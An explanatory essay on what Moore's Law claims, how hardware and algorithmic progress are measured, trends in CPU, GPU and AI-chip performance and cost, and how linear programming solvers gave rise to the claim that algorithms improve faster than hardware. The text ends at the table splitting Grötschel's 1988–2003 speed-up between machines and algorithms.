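# Moore's Law and the claim that algorithms improve faster than hardware

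## What Moore's Law says and how algorithmic progress is measured

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that carries transistors (tiny electrical switches), other components such as resistors, and the wiring between them. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the observation in 1965 with a doubling time of one year, and lengthened this to two years in 1975. Computers became faster and cheaper as chips gained components, so people came to use the law as the usual way to measure progress in computing.

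The speed of a computation depends on the hardware, but also heavily on the algorithm, the step-by-step method a program follows. Researchers keep finding algorithms that need fewer steps. Computer scientists often claim that algorithms have improved even faster than chips, a claim that White House advisers popularized in 2010. Checking it requires knowing what Moore's Law predicts and what it means for an algorithm to improve by some factor.

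### The 1965 forecast

*Electronics* magazine had asked Moore to predict the next ten years of the components industry. At the time, the military bought most integrated circuits, which cost more than equivalent circuits built from separate parts. Moore wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to buy electronics.

Moore (1965) started from cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it carries five components or ten, so the cost per component falls as designers add more. But each extra component can be defective, and past some point the share of working chips, or yield, drops so fast that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down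 to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975.

The number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. Larger chips were possible in 1965, but each component on them cost more.

Moore based his projection on a handful of points. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled plotting Fairchild's own products, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about sixty components that was still in the laboratory, and then extending the line for a decade. Tom Halfhill, writing in Microprocessor Report (2004), objected that ten doublings from 50 give 51,200, not 65,000. Counting from the single transistor of 1959 mostly resolves the discrepancy, because sixteen doublings turn 1 into 65,536.

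### The 1975 revision

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into factors that multiply. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he mostly meant that designers had removed wasted space between components.

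He based his new forecast on that split. Larger area accounted for 4.3 doublings, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6, a total of about sixteen in sixteen years. Moore thought designers had almost no waste left to remove, perhaps another factor of four. Area and finer lines alone had given 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the share of cleverness up to half, and so forecast a doubling every two years.

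Moore did not expect the slower pace to begin until near the end of the decade, because Intel was developing a series of very dense memory chips. Those chips failed because stray radiation erased the bits they stored, and the pace slowed immediately.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi found the 1975 analysis less sound than its reputation suggests. The last chip on Moore's line held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. With the plotted figure, the factor he attributed to cleverness would be 50 instead of 100. Tuomi also noticed that Moore had switched from counting components on the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to counting them on the most complex chip that anyone could make in 1975. The difference can be very large. In a chart that Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's chips fell below the line by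 a factor of between ten and a thousand.

### Eighteen months

The most quoted doubling time, 18 months, differs from both of Moore's. "I never said 18 months," he told the interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). In a passage in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he credits the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that if the number of components doubles every two years and the transistors also get faster, computer performance should double every 18 months.

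Microprocessor Report attributes the 18-month figure to people who wanted the law to fit the data and split the difference between 12 months and 24. House is the more likely source, since Moore was his colleague and credited him again in an interview with Engineer Live. If House is the source, the figure described performance from the start, and the many writers who apply it to component counts have confused the two. Tuomi found this mistake in the industry's own planning document for 2001.

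In his 1965 paper, Moore forecast that the cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, which implies that it would halve about every 18 months. However, neither Moore nor Halfhill traces the popular 18-month figure to that paper.

### What people have taken the law to mean

By 2006, Moore was remarking that people used his name for almost anything that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. People comparing hardware with algorithms use several of these versions of Moore's Law, which make different claims.

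Moore's own measure was components per chip, in both the cheapest-chip and the most-complex-chip versions of his law. A related measure is density, the number of transistors in a given area. Pressman (2017), in *Intel Keeps Insisting Moore's Law Isn't Dead*, described Intel defending the law in terms of density. But density doesn't account for growth in chip size. By Moore's figures, density rose 3,200-fold from 1959 to 1975, while the number of components per chip rose 64,000-fold. He treated density as one factor in his law rather than as the law itself.

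Moore's Law can reasonably be read as a claim about cost per transistor. Moore gave a figure for that cost in 1965, and in his 2006 retrospective he wrote that the law "is really about economics". Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip has twice the transistors at nearly the same cost, each transistor costs about half as much.

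House read Moore's Law as a claim about processor speed. Moore did present speed as a consequence of better chips, and in *Keynote Transcript* (1997) he estimated that it had increased about 20,000-fold since Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. That is a doubling about every 22 months, slower than House's rule. But Moore did not forecast a rate for speed in 1965 or 1975, and he did not forecast price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Tuomi found that by 2000 economists were stating the law in terms of price-performance, as a halving of the price of computing power every 18 months. This claim is much broader, since it covers whole computers and the markets where they are sold.

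Finally, Moore's Law can be understood as a target that companies worked to meet. Moore made this claim himself, though only in retrospect, when he told Scientific American that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete, and spent what it took. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of the law as "the only stable ruler" on which companies can rely, and finds such praise odd given the law's actual record. Moore's best evidence is that manufacturers, once they noticed that they were introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, moved to every two years to get ahead of one another. Tuomi denies that the law drove anything, and attributes the progress to the industry's unusual economics. The shift from three years to two is hard to reconcile with a flat denial, but it shows only that firms watched the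 trend. It doesn't show that the trend would have failed if they hadn't.

### Dennard scaling

Many careful people mixed up these readings of Moore's Law, but for about three decades it hardly mattered, because the quantities involved all improved together. The physical reason is Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Take a shrink to 0.7 of the old size, which Moore gave as the typical step from one generation of manufacturing technology to the next:

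- Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of the old area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
- It switches in 0.7 of the old time, so the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- Voltage and current both fall to 0.7. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses about half the power.

If a chip fits twice as many transistors into the same area and each uses half the power, it gives off the same heat per square millimetre. This constant heat density kept Moore's Law going. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that a chip that gained transistors without it would eventually melt.

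The cost per transistor also fell. Moore liked to say that his industry sold real estate, and that the price had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in it. At a constant price per acre, doubling the number of transistors on an acre halves the cost of each. Shrinking transistors therefore increased density and speed and lowered the cost per transistor at the same time, which Moore called a violation of Murphy's Law.

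House's figure of 18 months also follows from this. Moore reported in the 1997 keynote that the smallest features on a chip halved in size about every six years, which under Dennard scaling doubles the speed of a transistor every six years. Doubling the component count every two years contributes half a doubling of performance a year, and speed contributes a sixth, for a total of two thirds of a doubling a year, or one doubling every 18 months. This calculation overstates the growth in performance because it multiplies the number of transistors by their speed, and not all the extra transistors add useful work.

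Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. The voltage was the sticking point: below a certain level a transistor no longer switches cleanly between on and off. Rambus, a chip company, explains that once designers could not lower the voltage further, they could no longer hold power constant from one generation to the next and still collect the full gain in performance. Since then a chip with twice the transistors has not automatically been a chip that runs much faster, and a comparison with "Moore's Law" can come out differently depending on which reading the author has in mind. (Even the transistor count has lately fallen behind its old pace, according to Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*.)

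### Measuring progress in algorithms

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less computation by using better methods. Researchers can measure it by running the old and new methods on the same task and machine and comparing how much computation each needs. The speed-up factor is the old method's running time divided by the new method's.

History rarely does this for anyone. What usually survives is a record of an old program on an old machine and a new program on a new machine, with both changes lumped together. Separating them takes at least one more run. The times in this table are invented for illustration:

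| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 10,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| **New program** | 500 seconds | 5 seconds |

Only the machine changes from left to right, which gives a hardware factor of 100. Only the program changes from top to bottom, which gives an algorithm factor of 20. Together they reduce the running time from 10,000 seconds to 5, a total speed-up of 100 × 20 = 2,000. Moore's 1975 calculations had the same form, in which he measured some of the factors and got the last one by division.

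Real cases are often less simple, because the gain from an algorithm can depend on the machine. Suppose the new program needs a lot of memory, which only the new machine has, and finishes there in 2 seconds instead of 5. The total speedup is now 5,000. The algorithm factor is still 20 on the old machine, but it is 50 on the new one. Both measurements are correct, so readers need to know which machine a reported factor was measured on.

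The speed-up from a better algorithm can depend heavily on the size of the problem. Computer scientists describe an algorithm by its asymptotic complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with problem size, ignoring constant factors. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on n items, and a new one takes n times the base-2 logarithm of n. On 1,000 items, the old method takes a million steps and the new one about 10,000, a speed-up of 100. On a million items, they take a trillion and 20 million steps, a speed-up of 50,000. The speed-up from a faster chip mostly doesn't depend on problem size, since a machine that does 100 times as many steps per second finishes either job about 100 times sooner. Any single number for algorithmic progress therefore depends on the problem size chosen. It also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline, and a poor baseline exaggerates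 the improvement.

Progress is harder to measure for AI models, because a model has no single correct output to reach. Researchers choose a level of ability, such as a test score, and count the arithmetic used to train a model that reaches it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (such as adding or multiplying two numbers), and the total is the training compute. A contributor to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. People commonly call this algorithmic progress, but the contributor thinks the name is probably slightly misleading, since data may account for most of the gain. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the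 gain is 4, a model trained with the new method on 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with the old method on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which researchers call the new model's effective compute. This factor too may change with scale, so the same method may give a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one.

### Doubling times and common units

Some authors report growth per year, and others report growth per decade or a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year and 2^(120/*d*) in a decade.

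| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 100 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| 8 months | 2.83 times | about 33,000 times |

Small differences in the doubling period lead to huge differences in transistor counts over several decades. Microprocessor Report started from 50 transistors in 1965 and projected each version of the law to 2004. Doubling every 24 months gives 37 million transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 12 months 27.4 trillion. Intel's 2004 processors had between 125 million and 592 million.

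The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. If ten years separate the old and new hardware and algorithms in the invented example above, the hardware factor of 100 means a doubling every 18 months, the algorithm factor of 20 means one every 28 months, and the combined factor of 2,000 means one every 11 months.

Doubling times make different quantities look comparable. "Efficiency doubles every 8 months" describes the work an algorithm needs to produce a result, while "transistors double every 24 months" describes the number of parts on a chip. A chip with twice as many transistors does not necessarily finish a job in half the time, especially since 2005.

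A fair comparison of algorithmic and hardware progress measures how each affects the same quantity, which can be time, operations or dollars. The dollar cost of a result, for example, is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the first number, and better hardware raises the second. If new algorithms need one-twentieth as many operations and a dollar buys 100 times as many as before, the result costs 1/2,000 of what it did, and hardware has contributed the larger factor. The same calculation works for time, with operations per second in place of operations per dollar, but it can change which kind of progress contributed more, because the fastest machine doesn't always have the lowest cost per operation.

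## Processor chips since 1965: transistors, speed and price

The number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every two years for most of half a century, as Moore predicted. Growth has been slower in recent chips, though how much slower depends on which chips one counts.

### Transistor counts to 2025

The newest record is a database that Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, built with colleagues at MIT. It covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software, and GPUs, which began as graphics chips and now do much of the world's AI computation. The database became public on November 17, 2026, according to *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026). Koomey plots the geometric mean of CPU transistor counts for each year from 1975 to 2025, alongside a fitted trend and a line that doubles every two years. He concludes that Moore's Law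 is "definitely slowing".

A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the counts, so one enormous chip has little effect on it, and the series describes a typical CPU. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) instead takes the highest count in each year from 1971 to 2021, which is closer to what Moore counted in 1975. Typical chips could fall behind the largest ones simply because most buyers don't need more transistors.

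In *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer architecture, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026) start from a 2010 Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors. They calculate that Moore's Law would have led to 105.9 billion by 2022. Apple's M2, from that year, has 20 billion, about a fifth as many. (Their projection seems to cover thirteen years, since doubling every two years for twelve years would give 75 billion.) From the Intel processor to the M2, the count doubled about every three years.

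But the M2 is a laptop chip, and Apple makes much bigger ones. The M3 Ultra, released in 2025, has 184 billion transistors according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's list. That is a doubling every 2.1 years since the same Intel processor, almost exactly Moore's schedule. However, the M3 Ultra is two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined in one package. If only one die is counted, the doubling time is 2.4 years. Apple's chips also include a graphics processor, so all of these comparisons are between somewhat different kinds of chip.

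Trends fitted to the whole period mostly agree with Moore. Shape of Code found a doubling every two years since 1970 in Wikipedia's data. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of the same kind of data, found a doubling every 2.12 years. When it split the chips at the median year, the doubling time was 2.08 years for the earlier chips and 2.44 for the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because the later chips, which range from phone processors to giant server parts, scatter so widely around their trend that a real change would be hard to detect.

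Progress has slowed more clearly in memory chips, on which Moore based much of his 1975 forecast. DRAM chips, which are used for a computer's main memory, once quadrupled in capacity every three years. Manufacturers shipped 8-gigabit chips in 2014, 16-gigabit chips in 2019 and 24-gigabit chips in 2023, so Hennessy and colleagues expect the quadrupling from 8 to 32 gigabits to take at least ten years.

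### Speed after Dennard scaling

Processor speed fell behind much earlier than transistor counts did. The usual measure is SPECint, a suite of ordinary programs that work mainly with whole numbers. Hennessy and colleagues chart the best processors year by year relative to the VAX-11/780, a 1978 computer. To link scores from the suite's six versions between 1989 and 2017, they used machines that had scores on two successive versions. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates.

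| Period | SPECint growth per year | Doubling time | Clock speed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | about zero |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | about zero |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | about zero |

Even when processor speed was growing fastest, much of the gain came from better design rather than smaller transistors. From the mid-1980s, designers simplified processors' instructions, put small fast memories called caches on the chip, and made processors execute several instructions at once. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that better manufacturing and circuits alone would have raised speed by 35% a year, compared with the actual 52%. Over seventeen years, that difference compounds to a factor of 7.5.

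The break is clearest in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. It rose from 16.7 million in 1986 to 3.2 billion in 2003. The Xeon that represents 2022 in the textbook's chart also runs at 3.2 billion, although it can reach 5.1 billion briefly, until it gets too warm.

Heat has limited clock speeds. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Over about twenty years, designers lowered the voltage from 5 volts to just under 1, which cut the energy of each switch by a factor of about 25 and allowed faster clocks. Once Dennard scaling ended and the voltage stopped falling, any increase in clock speed meant at least as large an increase in heat. Intel's 80386 of 1985 used about 2 watts. A recent Xeon server processor uses 270 watts on a die about 2.5 centimetres across, which is close to the most that air can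 cool.

Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Intel canceled its fast single-core projects in 2004. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them, and some of the work usually has to happen in sequence. Under Amdahl's Law, if a fraction *s* of the work is sequential, *n* cores can speed the program up by at most a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If a tenth of the work is sequential, the speed-up is at most 4.7 with 8 cores and 8.8 with 64, and it cannot exceed 10 with any number of cores.

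Adding cores therefore increases the total work a chip can do far more than it shortens any single task. Across the Intel processors in the textbook's timeline, from 1982 to 2021, the peak instruction rate rose about 45,000-fold, while the time for one simple operation fell by a factor of 64.

The recent SPECint figures may even overstate single-core performance, because the fastest results since 2007 have come from runs in which the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, automatically spread the work over several cores. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2018) put the previous year's gain in single-core performance at only 3%.

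Performance has kept rising, though. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) collected 9,161 SPEC integer results from 2017 to 2024 and fitted a straight line that rises by about 1.1 points a year. The post suggests that possible causes are faster memory, larger caches and better prediction of which instruction comes next. Such linear growth doesn't match Moore's Law, because a fixed yearly gain is a smaller percentage each year.

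### AI chips

When power limits a chip, designers can still get more computation from it by using less energy on each useful operation. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch instructions and move data. A specialised chip does only one kind of calculation, so it can replace most of the circuits for those tasks with arithmetic circuits. Neural networks suit such chips unusually well because they consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time.

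The result is much faster growth than in SPECint. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Rahman finds that 16-bit floating-point operations per second on AI chips have risen by 36% a year. Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace, doubling about every two years according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

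Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew by 49% a year (uncertainty range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

Almost all of the growth came after mid-2024. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until then, and roughly doubled each year afterward as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A three-year window with a single big jump is weak evidence of a trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of about 40%.

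A longer comparison, however, supports the 49% figure. Nvidia's GB300, which entered Epoch AI's sales figures in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

Chip prices include profit margins, so if Nvidia halved its margin, measured price-performance would rise sharply without any change in the chips. Margins also affect comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar of the chips sold at the end of 2025. But Google did not sell the TPU v6e to outside customers during the period, so Epoch AI used an estimate of what Google paid to have it made, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's margin.

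Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, the remaining factor of roughly 1.7 comes from higher spending.

### Lower precision and matrix units

Much of the progress in AI chips comes from doing cheaper arithmetic. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or round it and store it in 16, 8 or even 4. Narrower numbers need smaller circuits and less energy, and more of them fit through the same connection to memory. Hennessy and colleagues list the energy cost of basic operations on a 7-nanometre chip:

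| Multiplication | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.31 |
| 16-bit floating point (standard format) | 0.34 |
| 16-bit floating point (bfloat16, a format for AI) | 0.21 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.07 |

Moving from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of 6, and moving to 8-bit integers cuts it by a factor of 19, without any improvement in the transistors. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, a 19-fold gain would take more than eight years.

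Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, are the other main source. While a conventional arithmetic unit multiplies individual pairs of numbers, a matrix unit multiplies whole blocks with one instruction and reuses each number several times before returning to memory. This can save a great deal of energy, because reading 32 bits from main memory takes nearly 200,000 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit integers.

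Rahman's figure of 36% a year is for 16-bit arithmetic only and counts the gains from tensor cores and newer number formats separately. Over the nine years between the P100 and the GB300, 36% a year compounds to a factor of 16, but the actual increase was a factor of about 200. The remaining factor of about 12 is a rough estimate of the gains that the 16-bit trend excludes.

Most of this factor probably comes from matrix units and larger packages, because Epoch AI's performance measure already adjusts for precision. It multiplies operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits. A chip that can perform 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 200 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 1,600 trillion bit-operations either way. A count of operations alone would double when the chip switched to 8-bit numbers.

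Gains from lower precision are hard to assign to either hardware or software. Rounding every number in a neural network to 8 bits can ruin its training, so researchers had to develop methods to prevent this, such as keeping the most sensitive sums in a wider format. These methods save little time unless the chip has 8-bit circuits, which are of little use for training without the methods. The speedup credited to each therefore depends on which one changes first, as it does for a program that needs the memory of a new machine.

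Studies of algorithmic progress in AI usually measure compute in FLOP, and they normally count each FLOP once, whatever its bit width. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore leaves the measured training compute unchanged, and the gain appears as faster or cheaper hardware even though software made it possible. SPECint has a milder version of this problem, since part of the rise in processor speed it measures comes from better compilers.

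Peak arithmetic can also miss improvements, because a chip that runs a language model often spends its time waiting for data. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### What a transistor costs

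Moore's economic argument depended on a steady price for processed silicon, which the industry delivered for a long time. Chipmakers process wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and cut them into dies. They name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, by a length in nanometres. Hennessy and colleagues report that a wafer at the 28-nanometre node cost about the same as one at 90 nanometres. The newer wafer held several times as many transistors.

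After 28 nanometres, prices rose steeply. A mask set is the collection of stencils with which a manufacturer prints one particular chip design.

| Process node | Cost of a processed wafer | Cost of a mask set |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | $4,000–5,000 | $1.5 million |
| 7 nanometres | about $10,000 | about $10 million |
| 5 nanometres | about $16,000 | about $20 million |

The processor designer AMD found that a working die of 250 square millimetres cost five times as much at 5 nanometres as at 45. Transistors still became cheaper over those generations because the density of logic circuits rose by much more than a factor of five, but the higher price of silicon offset much of the gain. Hennessy (2020) likewise presented the cost per transistor as falling more slowly than before.

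On-chip memory has fared worse, because SRAM, the type used in caches, has almost stopped shrinking. Its density was about a fifth of what ideal scaling would have given at 7 nanometres, and an eighth at 5 nanometres. If ideal scaling means that density rises with the inverse square of the node's length, the step from 7 to 5 nanometres should have doubled SRAM's density, but raised it by only about 20%. The price of a wafer rose by 60%, so at equal yields each bit of cache became about 30% more expensive.

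The cost of mask sets is a separate problem for specialised chips, which tend to have smaller production runs. A $20 million mask set adds $2 to the cost of each chip if a company sells 10 million of them, but $200 if it sells 100,000. Small runs are getting more expensive, yet specialisation is the best remaining way to improve performance.

The research effort behind each doubling has also grown. According to Shape of Code, engineers in the early days drew circuits by hand, and a chip with twice as many transistors took twice as many engineers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated the effort across the whole industry. They divided the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. In 2014, the last year of their data, doubling chip density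 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

If transistor density grows at a steady rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much to that growth, a decline of about 7% a year. Sustaining Moore's Law therefore took a rapidly growing research effort. The estimate depends on which research counts as relevant, since companies such as Intel also spend money on designing products, which has little to do with making transistors smaller.

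### Whether Moore's Law is dead

People who say that Moore's Law continues usually count the transistors in the largest product on the market. *Final transistor count update of 2025*, from the power-electronics trade fair PCIM, says the law is "still holding true" and cites Apple's regular records. Nvidia's B100, an AI chip with 208 billion transistors, also keeps pace with the law. In 2022, Intel set a target of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030.

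Manufacturers can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, and lower yields make large dies disproportionately expensive. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that at 5 nanometres, a die of 1 square centimetre costs about $35 and one of 2.25 square centimetres about $135. So companies make several smaller dies, called chiplets, and connect them in one package.

AMD built its first EPYC server processor, which has 32 cores, from four chiplets with a total area of 852 square millimetres. That is about 10% more silicon than the 777 square millimetres a single die would have needed, but AMD estimated that the single die would have cost 1.7 times as much. This is a real economic gain, and Moore's 1965 paper was about making integration cheaper. But chiplets also let the transistor count rise by adding silicon, without any improvement in the transistors. The extreme case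 of added silicon is Cerebras's Wafer Scale Engine 2, which occupies most of a wafer and has 2.6 trillion transistors, over ten times as many as the B100, although it uses the older 7-nanometre node.

Critics therefore prefer density, cost or speed. A journal article quoted in *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2022) proposes judging progress by density, so that making chips larger doesn't count as progress. Even in the law's best years, density grew substantially more slowly than transistor count. By the textbook's figures, density historically rose by about 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and larger dies accounted for the rest of the growth in transistor count.

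Intel's own history also supports the critics. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* describes a 2020 paper in *Science* in which Neil Thompson of MIT and others pointed out that Intel had relied on 14-nanometre technology since 2014. Under the two-year schedule, Intel should have moved to a newer technology at least twice in that time. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, conceded in 2023 that doubling now took closer to three years.

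That concession came from the company with the most to gain from denying it, and it matches the textbook's comparison of ordinary processors, so three years is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time for mainstream chips. The two-year rule still holds for the largest packages, whose buyers will pay for more silicon. Transistors stopped getting cheaper at the old rate somewhere after 28 nanometres, and processors stopped getting faster at House's 18-month rate around 2004.

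### One decade by different measures

The choice of measure matters for any comparison with algorithms. The table extends each rate to ten years. The rates come from somewhat different periods, and the price-performance rate is based on only three years of sales.

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law, 1975 version | 41% | 32 times |
| Transistors per package, Intel's 2010 chip to Apple's M3 Ultra | 40% | 29 times |
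| Transistors per chip, Intel's 2010 chip to Apple's M2 | 27% | 11 times |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 15% at most | 4 times at most |
| SPECint since 2015 | 9% | 2.4 times |
| Clock speed in short bursts | 2% | 1.2 times |
| AI chips: 16-bit operations per second | 36% | 22 times |
| AI chips: operations per unit of energy | 40% | 29 times |
| AI chips: performance per dollar | 49% | 54 times |

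The last figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year compounds to a factor of between 22 and 160 over a decade.

If a better algorithm cut the number of operations for some task to a twentieth over the same ten years, that improvement would be about 8 times the gain in SPECint and twice the growth in transistor count measured by the M2, but smaller than the growth predicted by Moore's Law. If the task runs well on AI chips and the buyer cares about cost, hardware improved almost three times as much as the algorithm.

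## Linear programming solvers, where the claim began

The best-known evidence that algorithms have improved faster than hardware comes from linear programming. A linear program is a planning problem of choosing quantities to get the highest profit or the lowest cost, where profits, costs and the use of resources all grow in proportion to those quantities. Software called a solver finds the best plan. Oil companies were using solvers by about 1960, and airlines later used them to assign aircraft and crews. Because companies sell solvers in numbered versions, researchers can run an old version and a new one on the same computer to measure the improvement from algorithms alone.

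### A small production plan

Suppose a workshop makes tables and benches. A table earns $500 and takes 6 boards and 1 hour of painting. A bench earns $400 and takes 4 boards and 2 hours of painting. Each day the workshop has 24 boards and 6 hours of painting. If it makes *x* tables and *y* benches, the linear program is:

- maximize 500*x* + 400*y*
- with 6*x* + 4*y* ≤ 24 (boards)
- and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6 (hours of painting), where *x* and *y* cannot be negative.

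The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which uses up both resources and earns $2,100.

If the workshop can't sell half a bench, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, in which some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. Rounding does not solve it, because 3 tables and 2 benches would need 26 boards, more than the workshop has, and 3 tables and 1 bench would earn only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is 4 tables and no benches, which earns $2,000. Mixed-integer programs can also express yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse, so they account for most practical use. They are also much harder to solve than ordinary linear programs.

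### What made solvers faster

George Dantzig invented the first widely used method, the simplex method, in 1947. The plans that stay within every limit form a region with flat sides, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along the edges to better corners. In the workshop, it could go from making nothing to 4 tables ($2,000), and from there to 3 tables and 1.5 benches ($2,100).

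In 1984, when many people thought solvers had improved about as far as they could, Narendra Karmarkar published a practical interior-point method. It moves through the inside of the feasible region instead of around its edge. The versions in today's solvers, called barrier methods, take few steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations.

The competition revived work on the simplex method. Every linear program has a partner problem, the dual, whose variables act as prices for the scarce resources. The dual simplex method works on this partner. In terms of the original problem, it starts from a plan that scores better than any possible plan but breaks some of the limits, then repairs those violations one at a time. Robert Bixby, who founded the solver company CPLEX in 1988 and later co-founded its rival Gurobi, reports solution times for an airline's fleet model in *Linear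 Programming* (2022). On the same computer, the original simplex method took 27,765 seconds, a barrier method took 1,400, and the dual simplex method with a better rule for choosing the next edge took 273, about a hundredth of the original method's time.

Two other improvements help every method. Presolve simplifies the model before the solver starts solving it. For example, it can remove a limit of ten tables a day if there are only enough boards for four. Sparse linear algebra skips the zero coefficients, which are numerous because most constraints in a large model involve only a few of its variables.

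Solvers for mixed-integer programs use a method called branch and bound. They first solve the problem without the whole-number rule. If the answer contains 1.5 benches, they split the problem into one version with at most 1 bench and another with at least 2, and solve each as a linear program. They drop a branch when even its fractional optimum is worse than a whole-number plan they have already found. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most improvements are meant to reduce it.

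Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional answers without removing any whole-number plan. In the workshop example, adding an eighth of the board constraint to a quarter of the painting constraint gives *x* + *y* ≤ 4.5. Since *x* and *y* are whole numbers, their sum can't exceed 4. With the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 4 added, the linear program gives 4 tables and no benches, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

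### From 82 years to one minute

In December 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on federal computing research with a box titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". PCAST conceded that progress is hard to quantify in areas such as speech recognition and chess, where better algorithms have improved the quality of the results as well as the speed. It took its figure for algorithmic progress from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin.

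Grötschel's example was a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute, an improvement of about 43 million times. He divided this between faster machines and better algorithms:

| 1988–2003 | Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 1.58 times | 18 months |
| Algorithms | 43,000 | 2.04 times | 12 months |

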